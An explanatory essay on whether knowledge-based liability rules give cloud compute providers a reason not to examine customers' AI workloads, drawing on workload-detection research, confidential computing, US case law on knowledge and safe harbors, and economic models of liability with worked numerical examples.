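# Do knowledge-based liability rules discourage compute providers from examining AI workloads?

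## What compute providers can see, and what the law means by knowledge

Compute providers rent out hardware on which customers train or run AI models, usually as a cloud service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market, with competitors such as CoreWeave and Lambda. Many laws protect companies from liability for hosting or carrying other people's material, as long as they do not know that the material is unlawful. Such rules may give companies a reason not to find out. AI developers often rent the machines for their largest jobs, so compute providers may have the same reason not to examine what their customers run.

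Suppose a provider leases 20,000 AI chips for 90 days to a new customer that says it will use them to run a customer-service chatbot. Three weeks in, an engineer monitoring the cluster's power draw notices that the chips run at full load and then pause together, about once a second, while almost no data travels to or from the internet. That looks like training a large model, not running a chatbot. Training is lawful in itself, but the customer has not explained it and might be using pirated books or acting for a buyer legally barred from using these chips. The provider has to decide whether to investigate or let the lease continue.

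### What a provider can see

What a provider can see depends on what it sells. A firm that sells access to a finished model runs the model, so every prompt passes through its software. A firm that rents out hardware supplies the machine, and the customer brings the code, the data and the model. Customers have the most control in "bare metal" rental, such as the leases Lambda advertises as giving the customer full control of the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what part firms that rent out hardware could play in AI regulation, and excludes firms that sell access to finished models from its definition of a compute provider.

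They also used privacy policies and interviews with commercial providers to catalogue what such firms collect. The information falls into three levels: identity and billing records, technical measurements of the hardware, and customer content (the code, data, model weights, prompts and outputs that a customer stores or processes). The first two levels make up usage metadata, which a provider sees without opening a customer's files.

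**Identity and billing.** The provider holds names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which people log in. Customers can falsify much of this, which is one reason for proposals to require know-your-customer checks. They can hardly falsify the billing data, because the provider itself meters the machines. Billing data alone yields an estimate of the computation available to a customer:

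computation available = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time leased × share of peak speed achieved

Heim and colleagues applied this to a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked. They estimated that it would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. On the same assumptions, a customer leasing 20,000 of these chips for 90 days could perform about a third of those operations. The customer may have divided that total among many small jobs, so it is the most that any single job could have used.

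**Technical measurements.** Power draw, traffic between machines and the activity of each chip help show what type of computing job, or workload, a customer is running. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips steadily busy, produce regular communication patterns among them, and exchange little data with outside systems. Providers already gathered many of these measurements to maintain their clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, likewise reports that existing provider data covers the core indicators regulators would need.

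Classifying workloads reliably from these measurements was harder. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at identifying which of ten model designs an AI workload used. But those classifiers were trained on clean research data, and a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as unsolved the problem of classifying workloads reliably while preserving customers' privacy.

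Researchers have since made a good deal of progress. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine basic readings, such as temperature, power and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Using only these readings, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, though it was less accurate when they disguised the training. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other workloads. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 workloads were training runs, the classifier would catch nearly all 20 but also raise about 30 false alarms, so a flag would justify asking questions but not much more.

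A provider that has handed over a bare machine may not get these readings, since software on the machine collects them. Power meters are an alternative. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole facility. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, by following the same rhythm of work and pause that the engineer noticed. Any other job with a similar rhythm can set it off, and the 96% is not a field result because the power traces came from a model of a data centre.

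All three studies sort workloads by type and do not try to establish their purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* had also asked whether usage data could show that an inference workload serves malicious cyberactivity. A classifier that recognises inference does not answer that question.

**Customer content.** Heim and colleagues found that a provider cannot verify which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation, without seeing the customer's code or data. Providers do not normally look at either without permission, unless the law or the health of the cluster requires it. The engineer in the example can therefore be nearly certain that a training run is under way without knowing whether anything is wrong with it. Evidence of pirated books would be in the customer's files, while evidence of a barred buyer may be in the identity records,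 and a better check at sign-up could have found it.

Confidential computing is a hardware protection that prevents a compute provider from reading a customer's data while the machine processes it. Ordinarily, the customer's prompts and model weights are readable in the machine's memory during processing, and anyone with enough control over the machine can copy them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which the processor encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds. Traffic between the processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips, is also encrypted. The hardware produces a signed measurement of the machine's software, traceable to the manufacturer, which the customer can check before entrusting any data to the machine.

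Protected mode now slows AI workloads only modestly. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training on eight chips. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and they assumed the security guarantee held without trying to break it. Energy use did not rise, so a provider can still monitor the power meter. But Nvidia's profiling tools stop tracing the chip's work in protected mode, so the provider loses some of the finer technical measurements as well as access to the content.

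*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) found that the main providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all offer this protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the company's last three chip generations and advertises one version as "keeping the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary". The newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection across a rack of 72 chips. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that such racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. These sources don't show how many customers switch the protection on. The same hardware might one day help a provider check more, since a customer could use it to prove one fact about a workload, such as which evaluation it ran, while revealing nothing else. Heim and colleagues considered those techniques promising but unproven in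 commercial use.

### What counts as knowing

If the customer in the example is training on pirated books, the customer is the one infringing copyright. A claim against the provider would normally rest on secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. The provider's best protection would be a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from liability if the company meets stated conditions.

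American copyright law has a well-known liability shield in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Limitation on Liability*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out the conditions for services that store users' material. The service must cut off repeat infringers and name an agent to receive complaints. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also either not know of the infringing material or act quickly to remove it after learning of it. Leaving aside whether a rented training cluster would qualify, the last condition shows how knowledge typically works in such rules. A provider that learns of infringement does not immediately become liable, but it must act against a paying customer or lose the shield.

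Everything then turns on what "knowledge" means, and lawyers use the word in several senses.

A person has actual knowledge when they are in fact aware of a specific unlawful item or activity. The US Supreme Court took the phrase literally in *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a case about the deadline for suing the managers of a pension plan. The time limit starts to run when the plaintiff "actually is aware of the relevant facts, not when he should be", as quoted in Benefits Law Advisor's *The Supreme Court Defines Actual Knowledge* (2020). According to SCOTUSblog's *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma*, the Court held unanimously that a person who receives disclosures but does not read them does not necessarily have actual knowledge of what they contain. By analogy, a provider with months of unread power logs does not necessarily know what the logs would show. Under the Ninth Circuit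 instruction on the copyright safe harbor, actual knowledge must concern specific infringing material, and a general awareness that customers could misuse the service is not enough.

Constructive knowledge is knowledge that courts attribute to a party because a reasonable party would have known. *Sulyma and Its Aftermath* (2022) explains that constructive knowledge could not start the limitations period in *Sulyma*, although actual knowledge or willful blindness could. The DMCA includes a standard between actual and constructive knowledge, which courts call "red flag" knowledge. A service has it when it is aware of facts that would have made a specific infringement objectively obvious to a reasonable person. The test considers only facts the service already had, so a service that never gathered any faces little risk under it.

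Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. The leading American authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed the patent and cleared the product. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent.

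The appeals court held that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk, and that this was enough. The Supreme Court found that standard too loose, but by eight votes to one it upheld the result on a stricter two-part test. A willfully blind defendant

1. subjectively believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

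Willful blindness requires more than recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, which is not knowing of a risk one should have known about. Pentalpha met the test, and the Court found its silence towards its own lawyer especially telling. The case concerned patents, but the doctrine comes from criminal law and courts use it widely. Natalya Shnitser noted in her SCOTUSblog analysis of *Sulyma* that defendants may still offer willful blindness as evidence of actual knowledge.

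Suppose two providers each face the opening case, and the customer really is training on pirated books. One investigates, gains access to the files and finds the books. The other notices the training run but does not investigate further.

| Standard | Provider that looked | Provider that did not look |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Knows, and must act or risk its protection | Does not know |
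| Constructive knowledge | Knows | Knows if a reasonable provider would have found out |
| Willful blindness | Adds nothing, since it already knows | Knows only if it thought piracy highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it |

Under an actual-knowledge rule, a provider that does not look is better off than one that does. *Global-Tech* narrows that advantage less than one might expect. An unexplained training run is weak evidence of piracy, so the provider probably lacks the belief that the test requires, and merely not asking is hard to describe as a deliberate action. The answer would change if an employee had passed on a credible tip about the books and a manager had then ordered the team to stop keeping logs for that cluster. Hiring an outside auditor and withholding the tip would be even closer to what Pentalpha did. Selling confidential computing to every customer is a much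 weaker case for willful blindness, because the provider makes that choice without a belief about any particular customer.

Partial investigation may be the worst position for a provider. If it asks a few questions and gets evasive answers, it may come to believe that something is probably wrong. If it then stops asking, it looks like it is avoiding finding out. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise either a full examination or none.

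Constructive knowledge, by contrast, gives providers a reason to examine workloads. If courts ask what a reasonable provider would have discovered, choosing not to look is no defence, and a provider that looked carefully and found nothing can cite its care. The incentive to stay ignorant therefore depends on the rule, and it weakens as courts expect more inquiry. However, these definitions come from copyright, patent and pension law, and a court deciding a case about an AI workload might combine them differently.

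### The hypothesis and the evidence that could test it

If a provider loses legal protection once it has knowledge, it can benefit financially from staying ignorant. That benefit is roughly the revenue and legal exposure it would put at stake by finding out, minus what it would gain from looking, such as catching fraud or avoiding a scandal. Knowledge-based liability rules discourage examination only if examining workloads makes a provider more likely to acquire the kind of knowledge that counts under the law, and if the provider cares enough about the consequences to change what it does.

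Economic models can show when liability rules give providers an incentive not to examine workloads and when they do the opposite, but they do not show how strongly real firms respond. Statutes and court decisions determine whether a provider that examines workloads actually risks losing its legal protection. If courts seldom hold an examination against the provider that conducted it, any remaining deterrent comes more from lawyers' caution than from the law itself.

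The providers' conduct is the most direct evidence and the hardest to interpret. Lu writes that the large providers have "deliberately limited their own visibility" into customer data, and found no public indication that they inspect the content of the models that customers train. This is consistent with liability rules discouraging inspection, but providers also have other reasons not to look, including customers who pay for secrecy, contract terms and privacy law. A case in which the liability rule changed while these other reasons stayed the same would help separate the motives. Banking, pollution control and cybersecurity may offer such comparisons, though a bank can read the transactions it processes, while a provider cannot read a workload if the customer has switched on confidential computing.

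## What economic models predict about the choice to look

The provider in the opening example has to decide whether to pay for information that could give it a legal duty. Economists have studied versions of that choice since the early 1990s, first for people whose activities might injure others, then for companies policing their own staff, and more recently for online platforms. Their models do not deal with compute providers, but a provider could make the same comparison between the average cost of looking and the average cost of not looking.

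### Learning about a risk

Liability may or may not give people a reason to find out how dangerous their activities are, depending on what the law expects of someone who has not found out (Shavell, 1992, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*).

Suppose a factory stores a new chemical that is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $1m of damage if it spills. The chance of a spill is 10%, and a $30,000 valve would cut it to 5%. A free test would show whether the chemical is harmful. If it is, the valve prevents $50,000 of expected damage and is worth buying. If the owner skips the test, the valve prevents only $25,000 of damage on average, which is less than its price, so a sensible owner would not buy it. The test is worth $10,000 to society, because half the time it leads the owner to spend $30,000 to prevent $50,000 of expected damage.

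Whether the owner wants the test is another matter. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, set out the rules that Shavell compared and extended the analysis. Four of their rules matter here:

- Under strict liability, the owner pays for all damage, whatever it knew and however careful it was.
- Under "complete" negligence, an owner who stayed ignorant pays for all damage. An owner who learned the risk and took suitable care pays for none.
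- Under "conditional" negligence, the owner must take the care that would have been right if it had obtained any information worth obtaining.
- Under "actual information" negligence, the owner must take only the care that is right given what it actually knows.

Applied to the factory, they give these average costs to the owner:

| Rule | Cost without the test | Cost with the test | Owner's gain from testing |
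|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Complete negligence | $50,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Conditional negligence | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Actual information | $0 | $15,000 | −$15,000 |

Under strict liability, the test is worth exactly as much to the owner as to society, which is Shavell's general result for that rule. Under complete negligence, it is worth more to the owner than to society, because a careful owner does not pay for any spill that still happens. Under conditional negligence, an owner who has not tested buys the valve every time to be safe, so the test saves the owner the cost of the valve in the half of cases where it is not needed.

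Under the actual-information rule, the owner would refuse the test even though it is free, because an owner who skips it buys no valve and owes nothing, while one who takes it has to buy a valve half the time. Of the four rules, this one is closest to a safe harbor that depends on actual knowledge. A constructive-knowledge standard is closer to conditional negligence, under which Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that the private value of information is never negative.

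Even the actual-information rule does not always penalise learning. If the valve cost $20,000, the ignorant owner would have to buy it, since it would prevent $25,000 of damage on average. A test would then save money by showing that half the valves were unnecessary. The incentive to learn therefore depends on how much the law requires of a party that knows nothing. A provider that had to take expensive precautions with every unexamined workload would have a reason to examine them, if only to avoid the precautions, but knowledge-based safe harbors require almost nothing of a provider that has not examined its workloads.

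Shavell assumed that people care only about their average costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle added people who dislike risk and can buy liability insurance. For them, learning whether their activity is dangerous is a gamble, because they face higher costs if it is, whereas they can insure at the average price if they stay ignorant. In their model, this can make people prefer ignorance even under strict liability. An insurance policy can remove the problem by paying a rebate to policyholders who learn that they are high-risk and take the extra care. The incentive to stay ignorant probably matters less to Amazon or Microsoft, which can absorb a large loss, than to a small provider that depends on its insurer.

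### When looking produces evidence

Unlike a factory spill, many harms come to light only if somebody looks for them, and a company that looks may find evidence that investigators can use against it. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that this can discourage a company from policing itself. American companies can be criminally liable for offences that employees commit at work, even if managers tried to prevent them. Internal policing lowers a company's expected penalty by deterring some offences, but also raises it by making the authorities more likely to learn of those that remain.

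Suppose employees commit ten offences a year, the authorities detect 10% of them, and the company is fined $1m for each one detected. The expected penalty is $1m. A monitoring programme deters four of the ten offences, but its reports and logs raise the detection rate for the other six to 30%. The expected penalty rises to $1.8m, so the company would reject even a free programme. If the law halved the fine for companies that monitor, the expected penalty would fall to $900,000, and the programme would be worth having if it cost less than $100,000.

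Arlen's problem differs from Shavell's because it does not depend on a knowledge requirement and can arise even under strict liability, the rule that works best in the factory example. It applies only partly to compute providers, because a provider is not automatically liable for its customers in the way an employer is for its staff. But an examination leaves a record in the provider's files, and a plaintiff could use that record to connect a harm to a particular cluster, which they might never have done otherwise.

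### Platforms that screen their customers

Of the businesses economists have modelled, online platforms are the most similar to compute providers. In *Rethinking liability rules for online hosting platforms*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2020) analysed the incentives of services that host other people's material in the EU. They concluded that voluntary monitoring may fall short of what is best for society, partly because of externalities (costs and benefits that fall on others). Their analysis is informal, so it gives a reason to expect too little monitoring but does not identify a threshold at which monitoring begins.

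The formal model in Hua and Spier's *Holding Platforms Liable* (2024) does have a threshold. A platform charges firms for access to users. Some firms are safe and some are harmful, and the platform can tell them apart only by spending money on "auditing". The more it spends, the more harmful firms it detects and blocks. Harmful firms gain more from access than safe ones do, but the harm they cause exceeds that gain. In the version closest to cloud computing, the victims have no say over whether the interaction happens, and Hua and Spier note that the analysis would be the same if the victims were outsiders.

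Suppose a safe firm gains $600 from access to a platform and causes no harm, while a harmful firm gains $800 and causes $1,000 of harm that it cannot pay for. The platform charges $600, the most that safe firms will pay. Blocking a harmful firm would benefit society by $200, the $1,000 of harm avoided minus the firm's $800 gain. But a platform with no liability would lose its $600 fee by blocking the firm, so it does not audit. Nor does it audit if it is liable for $300 or $500 per harmful firm, because the fee still exceeds the liability. The platform starts auditing only once its liability per harmful firm exceeds $600.

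At $800 of liability, blocking a harmful firm saves the platform $200, which equals the benefit to society. At the full $1,000, blocking one saves the platform $400, so it audits more than it should. This is why the best level of platform liability can be lower than the harm that the firms leave unpaid, as Hua and Spier found. If the firms can pay for the harm, their own liability keeps the harmful ones away, so platform liability is unnecessary.

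Hua and Spier vary how much the platform owes but do not make its liability depend on what it knows. Their result for a platform without liability still applies to an actual-knowledge rule, because their platform blocks every harmful firm it detects. Under such a rule it would never owe anything, so it would have no more reason to audit than a platform with full immunity.

Liability does not always lead to examination either. In Hua and Spier's model, when firms bear much of the harm they cause, harmful firms gain less from access to the platform than safe ones do. The platform can then drive the harmful firms away by raising its price, without auditing anyone. A compute provider facing new liability might likewise charge more, demand a deposit or turn away unfamiliar customers, without learning more about the workloads it accepts.

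Other models give mixed results on whether platform liability is worth having. Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2025), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, studied a marketplace that can remove products that infringe intellectual property. Liability raised or lowered the marketplace's commission, depending on how screening affected sales volume. It could encourage or discourage innovation, and where it discouraged innovation, everyone in the model was worse off, including buyers and innovators. According to Hua and Spier, De Chiara and colleagues (2021) found that strict liability can be desirable for hosting platforms when the copyright owners are not on the platform, as is usually the case for an author whose book ends up in a customer's training data. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, compared strict liability with negligence, neither of which lets a platform escape liability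 by not knowing, and found that both can motivate a platform to take efficient care.

### A worked example

These pieces can be put together for a compute provider, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose that 2% of workloads of a certain kind will each cause $10m of harm, so that the average unexamined workload causes $200,000. An examination costs $20,000 and always finds the problem. The provider then terminates the customer and loses $500,000. In one find in ten it acts too late, the harm happens anyway, and the provider is liable because it knew. The average cost of looking has three parts:

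cost of looking = examination + lost customers + liability for acting late

= $20,000 + (2% × $500,000) + (2% × 10% × $10m)

= $20,000 + $10,000 + $20,000 = $50,000

Looking is plainly worthwhile for society here, since it prevents $180,000 of expected harm. Whether it is worthwhile for the provider depends on the rule:

| Rule | Cost of looking | Cost of not looking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
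| Actual knowledge | $50,000 | $0 | Not looking |
| Actual knowledge, with a full shield for late action | $30,000 | $0 | Not looking |
| Intent only | $30,000 | $0 | Not looking |
| Constructive knowledge | $50,000 | $200,000 × chance a court says the provider should have known | Looking, if that chance is above 25% |
| Negligence, with examination as due care | $30,000 | $200,000 | Looking |
| Strict liability | $50,000 | $200,000 | Looking |

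Under negligence, looking costs only $30,000 because a provider that has examined the workload has taken due care and does not pay if it acts too late. Under an intent-only rule, which the US Supreme Court came close to adopting for copyright in *Cox v. Sony*, a provider is liable only if it intends its service to be used for the wrong. Looking then adds no liability, but it brings no reward either. A provider that looked could even keep the harmful customer and lose only the $20,000 it spent on the examination.

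A full shield for late action removes the $20,000 of liability but leaves the other $30,000. Lawmakers sometimes offer partial protection of this kind through a Good Samaritan clause, such as Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, under which a service does not lose its safe harbor merely because it searched voluntarily. Such a clause may remove a penalty for looking, but it does not cover the cost of the examination or replace the lost customer, so on these figures protection alone does not make looking profitable.

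The example also separates two ways in which knowledge-based rules can be said to discourage examination. The first is that, compared with full immunity, they deter looking by making it more expensive. A provider with full immunity would pay $20,000 for the examination and could ignore whatever it found. The knowledge rule adds $30,000, because the provider must give up harmful customers and faces liability when it is slow to act. The second is that, compared with strict liability, the knowledge rule removes a $200,000 reason to look, which on these figures is a much larger effect. A provider would decline to look under either a knowledge rule or full immunity, so observing that providers do not look would not show which effect was responsible.

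### Changing the assumptions

The 25% threshold for constructive knowledge is the cost of looking divided by the expected harm. The examination accounts for 10 percentage points ($20,000 out of $200,000), the lost customer for 5, and late action for 10. Shielding providers from liability for late action would lower the threshold to 15%. This shield does nothing by itself under an actual-knowledge rule, but it can change the outcome where courts already expect some inquiry.

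**Rare harms.** If only 0.2% of workloads were harmful, looking would cost $23,000 on average and not looking $20,000, even under strict liability. Not looking would also be the right choice, because a $20,000 examination would prevent only $18,000 of harm. Fully examining every workload makes sense only where harm is fairly common or very large. A cheap first screen can change this. If billing records and power readings identified a group of workloads ten times as likely as average to be harmful, the rate in that group would be back to 2%, and the provider could examine only those workloads. But a provider that stopped after the screen would run the legal risk of any partial investigation.

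**False alarms.** Real examinations miss some problems and flag some lawful customers. Missing a problem costs the provider nothing under an actual-knowledge rule, but it loses good customers to false alarms under any rule. If the provider wrongly terminated 3% of its lawful customers, the cost of looking would rise by $14,700 and the threshold for constructive knowledge would rise from 25% to about 32%. A provider would presumably question a customer before cutting it off, which is slower but cheaper. It would also lose less if it had a waiting list, because it could rent the chips to someone else.

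A lawful customer may have trade secrets in its code and prefer a provider that doesn't look. If examination drove away one lawful customer in 20, that would add $24,500 to the cost of looking and, together with the false alarms, raise the threshold to about 45%. The incentive to look is more robust under strict liability. On these figures, the provider would have to lose about 31% of its lawful customers, through false alarms or departures, before looking cost more than it saved.

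Hua and Spier also modelled retail platforms, where buyers can decline a purchase. If buyers see how much auditing the platform does and care about all the harm, they pay more for products on a well-audited platform. The platform then audits more than is ideal, and liability does not change how much it audits. This reasoning applies poorly to rented computing, because the customer who pays the provider is the one being examined, while the examination would benefit strangers whose books or bank accounts are at risk. This corresponds to the case in Hua and Spier's model where buyers ignore the harm altogether, and the retail platform behaves like one whose victims have no say.

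**Reputation and the provider's own losses.** So far, the provider's only losses from a harmful workload have been legal. It might also lose business after a scandal, or go unpaid by a customer who used stolen cards. Under an actual-knowledge rule with no shield, looking becomes worthwhile once these other losses would reach about $2.8m per harmful workload, since looking avoids nine in ten of them. With a full shield for late action, the threshold is about $1.7m. Here too, the shield matters when the provider already has some other reason to look.

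This is probably the most important qualification to the prediction that providers will choose not to look. A provider may examine workloads closely for payment fraud, which costs it money directly, and not at all for pirated training data, which costs it nothing until it knows. However, the incentives from reputation and liability may not simply add together. According to Hua and Spier, Yasui (2022) found that when a platform is strictly liable, buyers give less weight to how safe they think a product is, which weakens sellers' incentive to build a good reputation. A provider that looked but acted too late could also suffer a worse scandal than one that never knew.

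The $200,000 cost of not looking under strict liability assumes that every victim finds the provider and sues. Arlen's argument applies if some do not. If examination records would reveal the provider's role in every late case, but victims would otherwise trace only one harm in five, not looking would cost $40,000 and looking would cost $50,000, so strict liability would no longer be enough to make the provider look. This case could easily be realistic, because victims of a fraud carried out with an AI model may have no idea whose chips trained it.

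In this example, a provider worth less than about $1.7m would not look even under strict liability, because bankruptcy would spare it most of the $10m in damages. Large cloud companies could pay a $10m claim, but the same logic applies to them if the harm runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

The chance that a court says the provider should have known is the hardest quantity to estimate. It depends partly on what other providers do, because courts often treat industry custom as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what is reasonable. Suppose the chance is 5% when no provider examines workloads and 60% when most do. The expected cost of not looking rises from $10,000 in the first case, where no provider has a reason to start looking, to $120,000 in the second, where those already looking have no reason to stop. Either practice could therefore persist under the same rule, and a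 single judgment or published standard might move the industry from one to the other.

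## American statutes and court decisions: when looking has cost a service its protection

Since the early 1990s, American courts have been deciding whether a service that looks at its users' material faces more liability than one that does not. The first cases were two defamation suits in New York.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the developer of an electronic newsletter sued CompuServe, an early online service, over remarks in a rival newsletter, Rumorville. CompuServe carried Rumorville in a forum that an outside contractor managed, and had no chance to read an issue before subscribers did. The federal court compared CompuServe to a library or a newsstand, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knows or has reason to know of the defamation. CompuServe had no such knowledge and won without a trial.

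Prodigy, a competitor, monitored its users more closely. It published content guidelines, used software to screen messages for offensive words, and appointed "board leaders" who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user of its finance board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud in a share offering. The brokerage sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy's editorial control made it a publisher, like a newspaper. A publisher, unlike a newsstand, cannot defend itself by saying it did not know what it was distributing. Stratton Oakmont therefore did not have to show that anyone at Prodigy had read the message, even though users posted about 60,000 messages a day.

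Prodigy lost protection because it moderated posts in general, whether or not it knew about this one. The equivalent for a compute provider would be a rule that made it liable for every workload because it examined some. *Stratton Oakmont* was one trial judge's ruling and did not bind other courts, but Congress took it seriously enough to override it within a year.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has two operative clauses. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, which would have protected Prodigy from Stratton Oakmont's defamation suit. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for restricting access, voluntarily and in good faith, to material that it considers objectionable, such as when a user sues over a deleted post.

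A service keeps its immunity under (c)(1) even after it learns of the defamation. Kenneth Zeran had complained to America Online about hoax advertisements that gave his telephone number, and argued that the company, like a newsstand, became liable once it had notice. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). It reasoned in part that liability based on notice would deter services from policing themselves, because a service that investigated and screened posts would acquire notice more often. The court was predicting how services would respond to incentives, not making a finding about how they had behaved. By removing the liability, Congress removed the penalty for looking, but it also left services free to ignore what they find.

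A compute provider probably meets the statutory definition of a protected service, which covers systems that give multiple users access to a server. But most claims about AI workloads would fall outside the protection, because Section 230(c)(1) bars only claims that treat the service as a publisher or speaker. A family that lost its savings to an AI-driven fraud would more likely sue the provider for renting out its machines carelessly. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). It let the parents of two boys killed in a speeding car sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because the duty to design a reasonably safe product does not depend on publishing anything.

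Section 230 would be more useful to a provider if a customer's chatbot defamed someone, since that claim is about speech. Subsection (c)(2) may also not cover a provider that stops a training run, because it is unclear whether cutting off the use of chips counts as restricting access to "material". Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it gives a provider no protection in cases about pirated books.

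### The copyright safe harbor

A provider whose customer stores pirated books would rely on section 512(c) of the DMCA, which covers material that a service stores at a user's direction. The section fits a folder of those books on rented storage fairly well, but it is less clear whether it covers the further copies that a training job makes in memory.

Judge Jordan explained how the safe harbor works in the Eleventh Circuit's *Athos Overseas Limited Corp. v. YouTube, Inc* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. If a service has a working policy of terminating repeat infringers, its duties depend on what it has learned:

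1. A service that knows nothing in particular need not search. Under section 512(m), protection does not depend on "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity".
2. A service with grounds for suspicion still need not investigate. If it would have to investigate to tell whether material infringes, the facts it already has are not red flags.
3. A service that knows of a specific infringement, or of facts that make one obvious, must quickly remove the material or block access to it, even if nobody has complained.
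4. A service that receives a valid notice from a copyright owner must remove the material that the notice identifies. It need not look for other copies.

The provider whose engineer noticed the unexplained training run has at most grounds for suspicion, so it could do nothing and keep its protection.

Notices from copyright owners would rarely give a compute provider knowledge of infringement. A valid notice must contain enough information for the service to locate the material, and owners can search YouTube but not a customer's private storage. Owners supply much of the knowledge that triggers a video site's duty to remove material, but on a rented cluster that knowledge would have to come from the provider's own examination or from an insider. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, a tip from someone who does not own the copyright does not give the service actual knowledge, although it can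 be a red flag.

Section 512(m) lets a service keep its protection without monitoring, but it has no Good Samaritan clause to protect a service that does monitor. However, the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote in their report that courts should not remove a service's protection solely because it ran a monitoring program. Whether courts follow this in practice has to be judged from their decisions.

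**Viacom v. YouTube (2012).** Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips. YouTube's employees had surveyed the site and estimated that 75–80% of its streams contained copyrighted material. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that such estimates were not knowledge of specific infringements, so the survey did not hurt YouTube's defence. But the court revived the suit because of internal emails about identifiable programmes. In one, a founder listed well-known programmes whose clips were still on the site and recommended removing the blatantly illegal ones. The trial judge then had to decide whether YouTube had known of any of the clips in dispute. YouTube won again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014, roughly two years after the suit was revived.

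In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), human review endangered a service's protection. LiveJournal hosted a celebrity gossip community in which volunteer moderators, led by a paid employee, read every submission and published about a third. Some of those posts contained photographs belonging to Mavrix, an agency. The Ninth Circuit held that if the moderators were LiveJournal's agents, a jury might find that LiveJournal, rather than its users, had put the photographs on the site, and the safe harbor would then not apply. But the moderators were choosing posts for their news value, and the court distinguished this from screening for infringement or pornography, which it thought compatible with the safe harbor. A compute provider that checks workloads for unlawful use looks more like a service that screens for infringement, while one that helps a customer select its training data might be closer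 to LiveJournal.

**Capitol Records v. Vimeo (2025).** Record companies sued Vimeo in 2009 over videos that used their music. Vimeo's staff had watched some of the videos, "liked" some, featured some on a Staff Picks channel and made others harder to find. It took Vimeo about 15 years to establish that it had kept its legal protection despite this involvement. The Second Circuit reasoned that an employee could recognise a famous song without knowing whether the uploader had a licence or a fair-use defence, so the infringement was not obvious. It also found that the staff's choices did not give Vimeo control over infringement, because they affected a tiny percentage of videos and left users free to post what they wished.

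**Athos v. YouTube (2026).** Athos owns the copyright in many classic Mexican and Latin American films. YouTube computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, for every uploaded video and lets copyright owners find matches to their films. Athos objected to the terms of Content ID, the most powerful matching tool, so it declined to use it and hired a law firm to find copies by hand. It then argued that a single takedown request, combined with the fingerprints, gave YouTube knowledge of every other copy on the site.

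The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument on the facts, because YouTube did not run its matching tools automatically across the site. It added that the result would have been the same even if YouTube had done so. The tools could detect that two videos were alike, but not whether the uploader had a licence or was making fair use of the film, so they produced only lists of possible infringements. Such lists did not give YouTube actual knowledge of the infringements among them or make it willfully blind to them.

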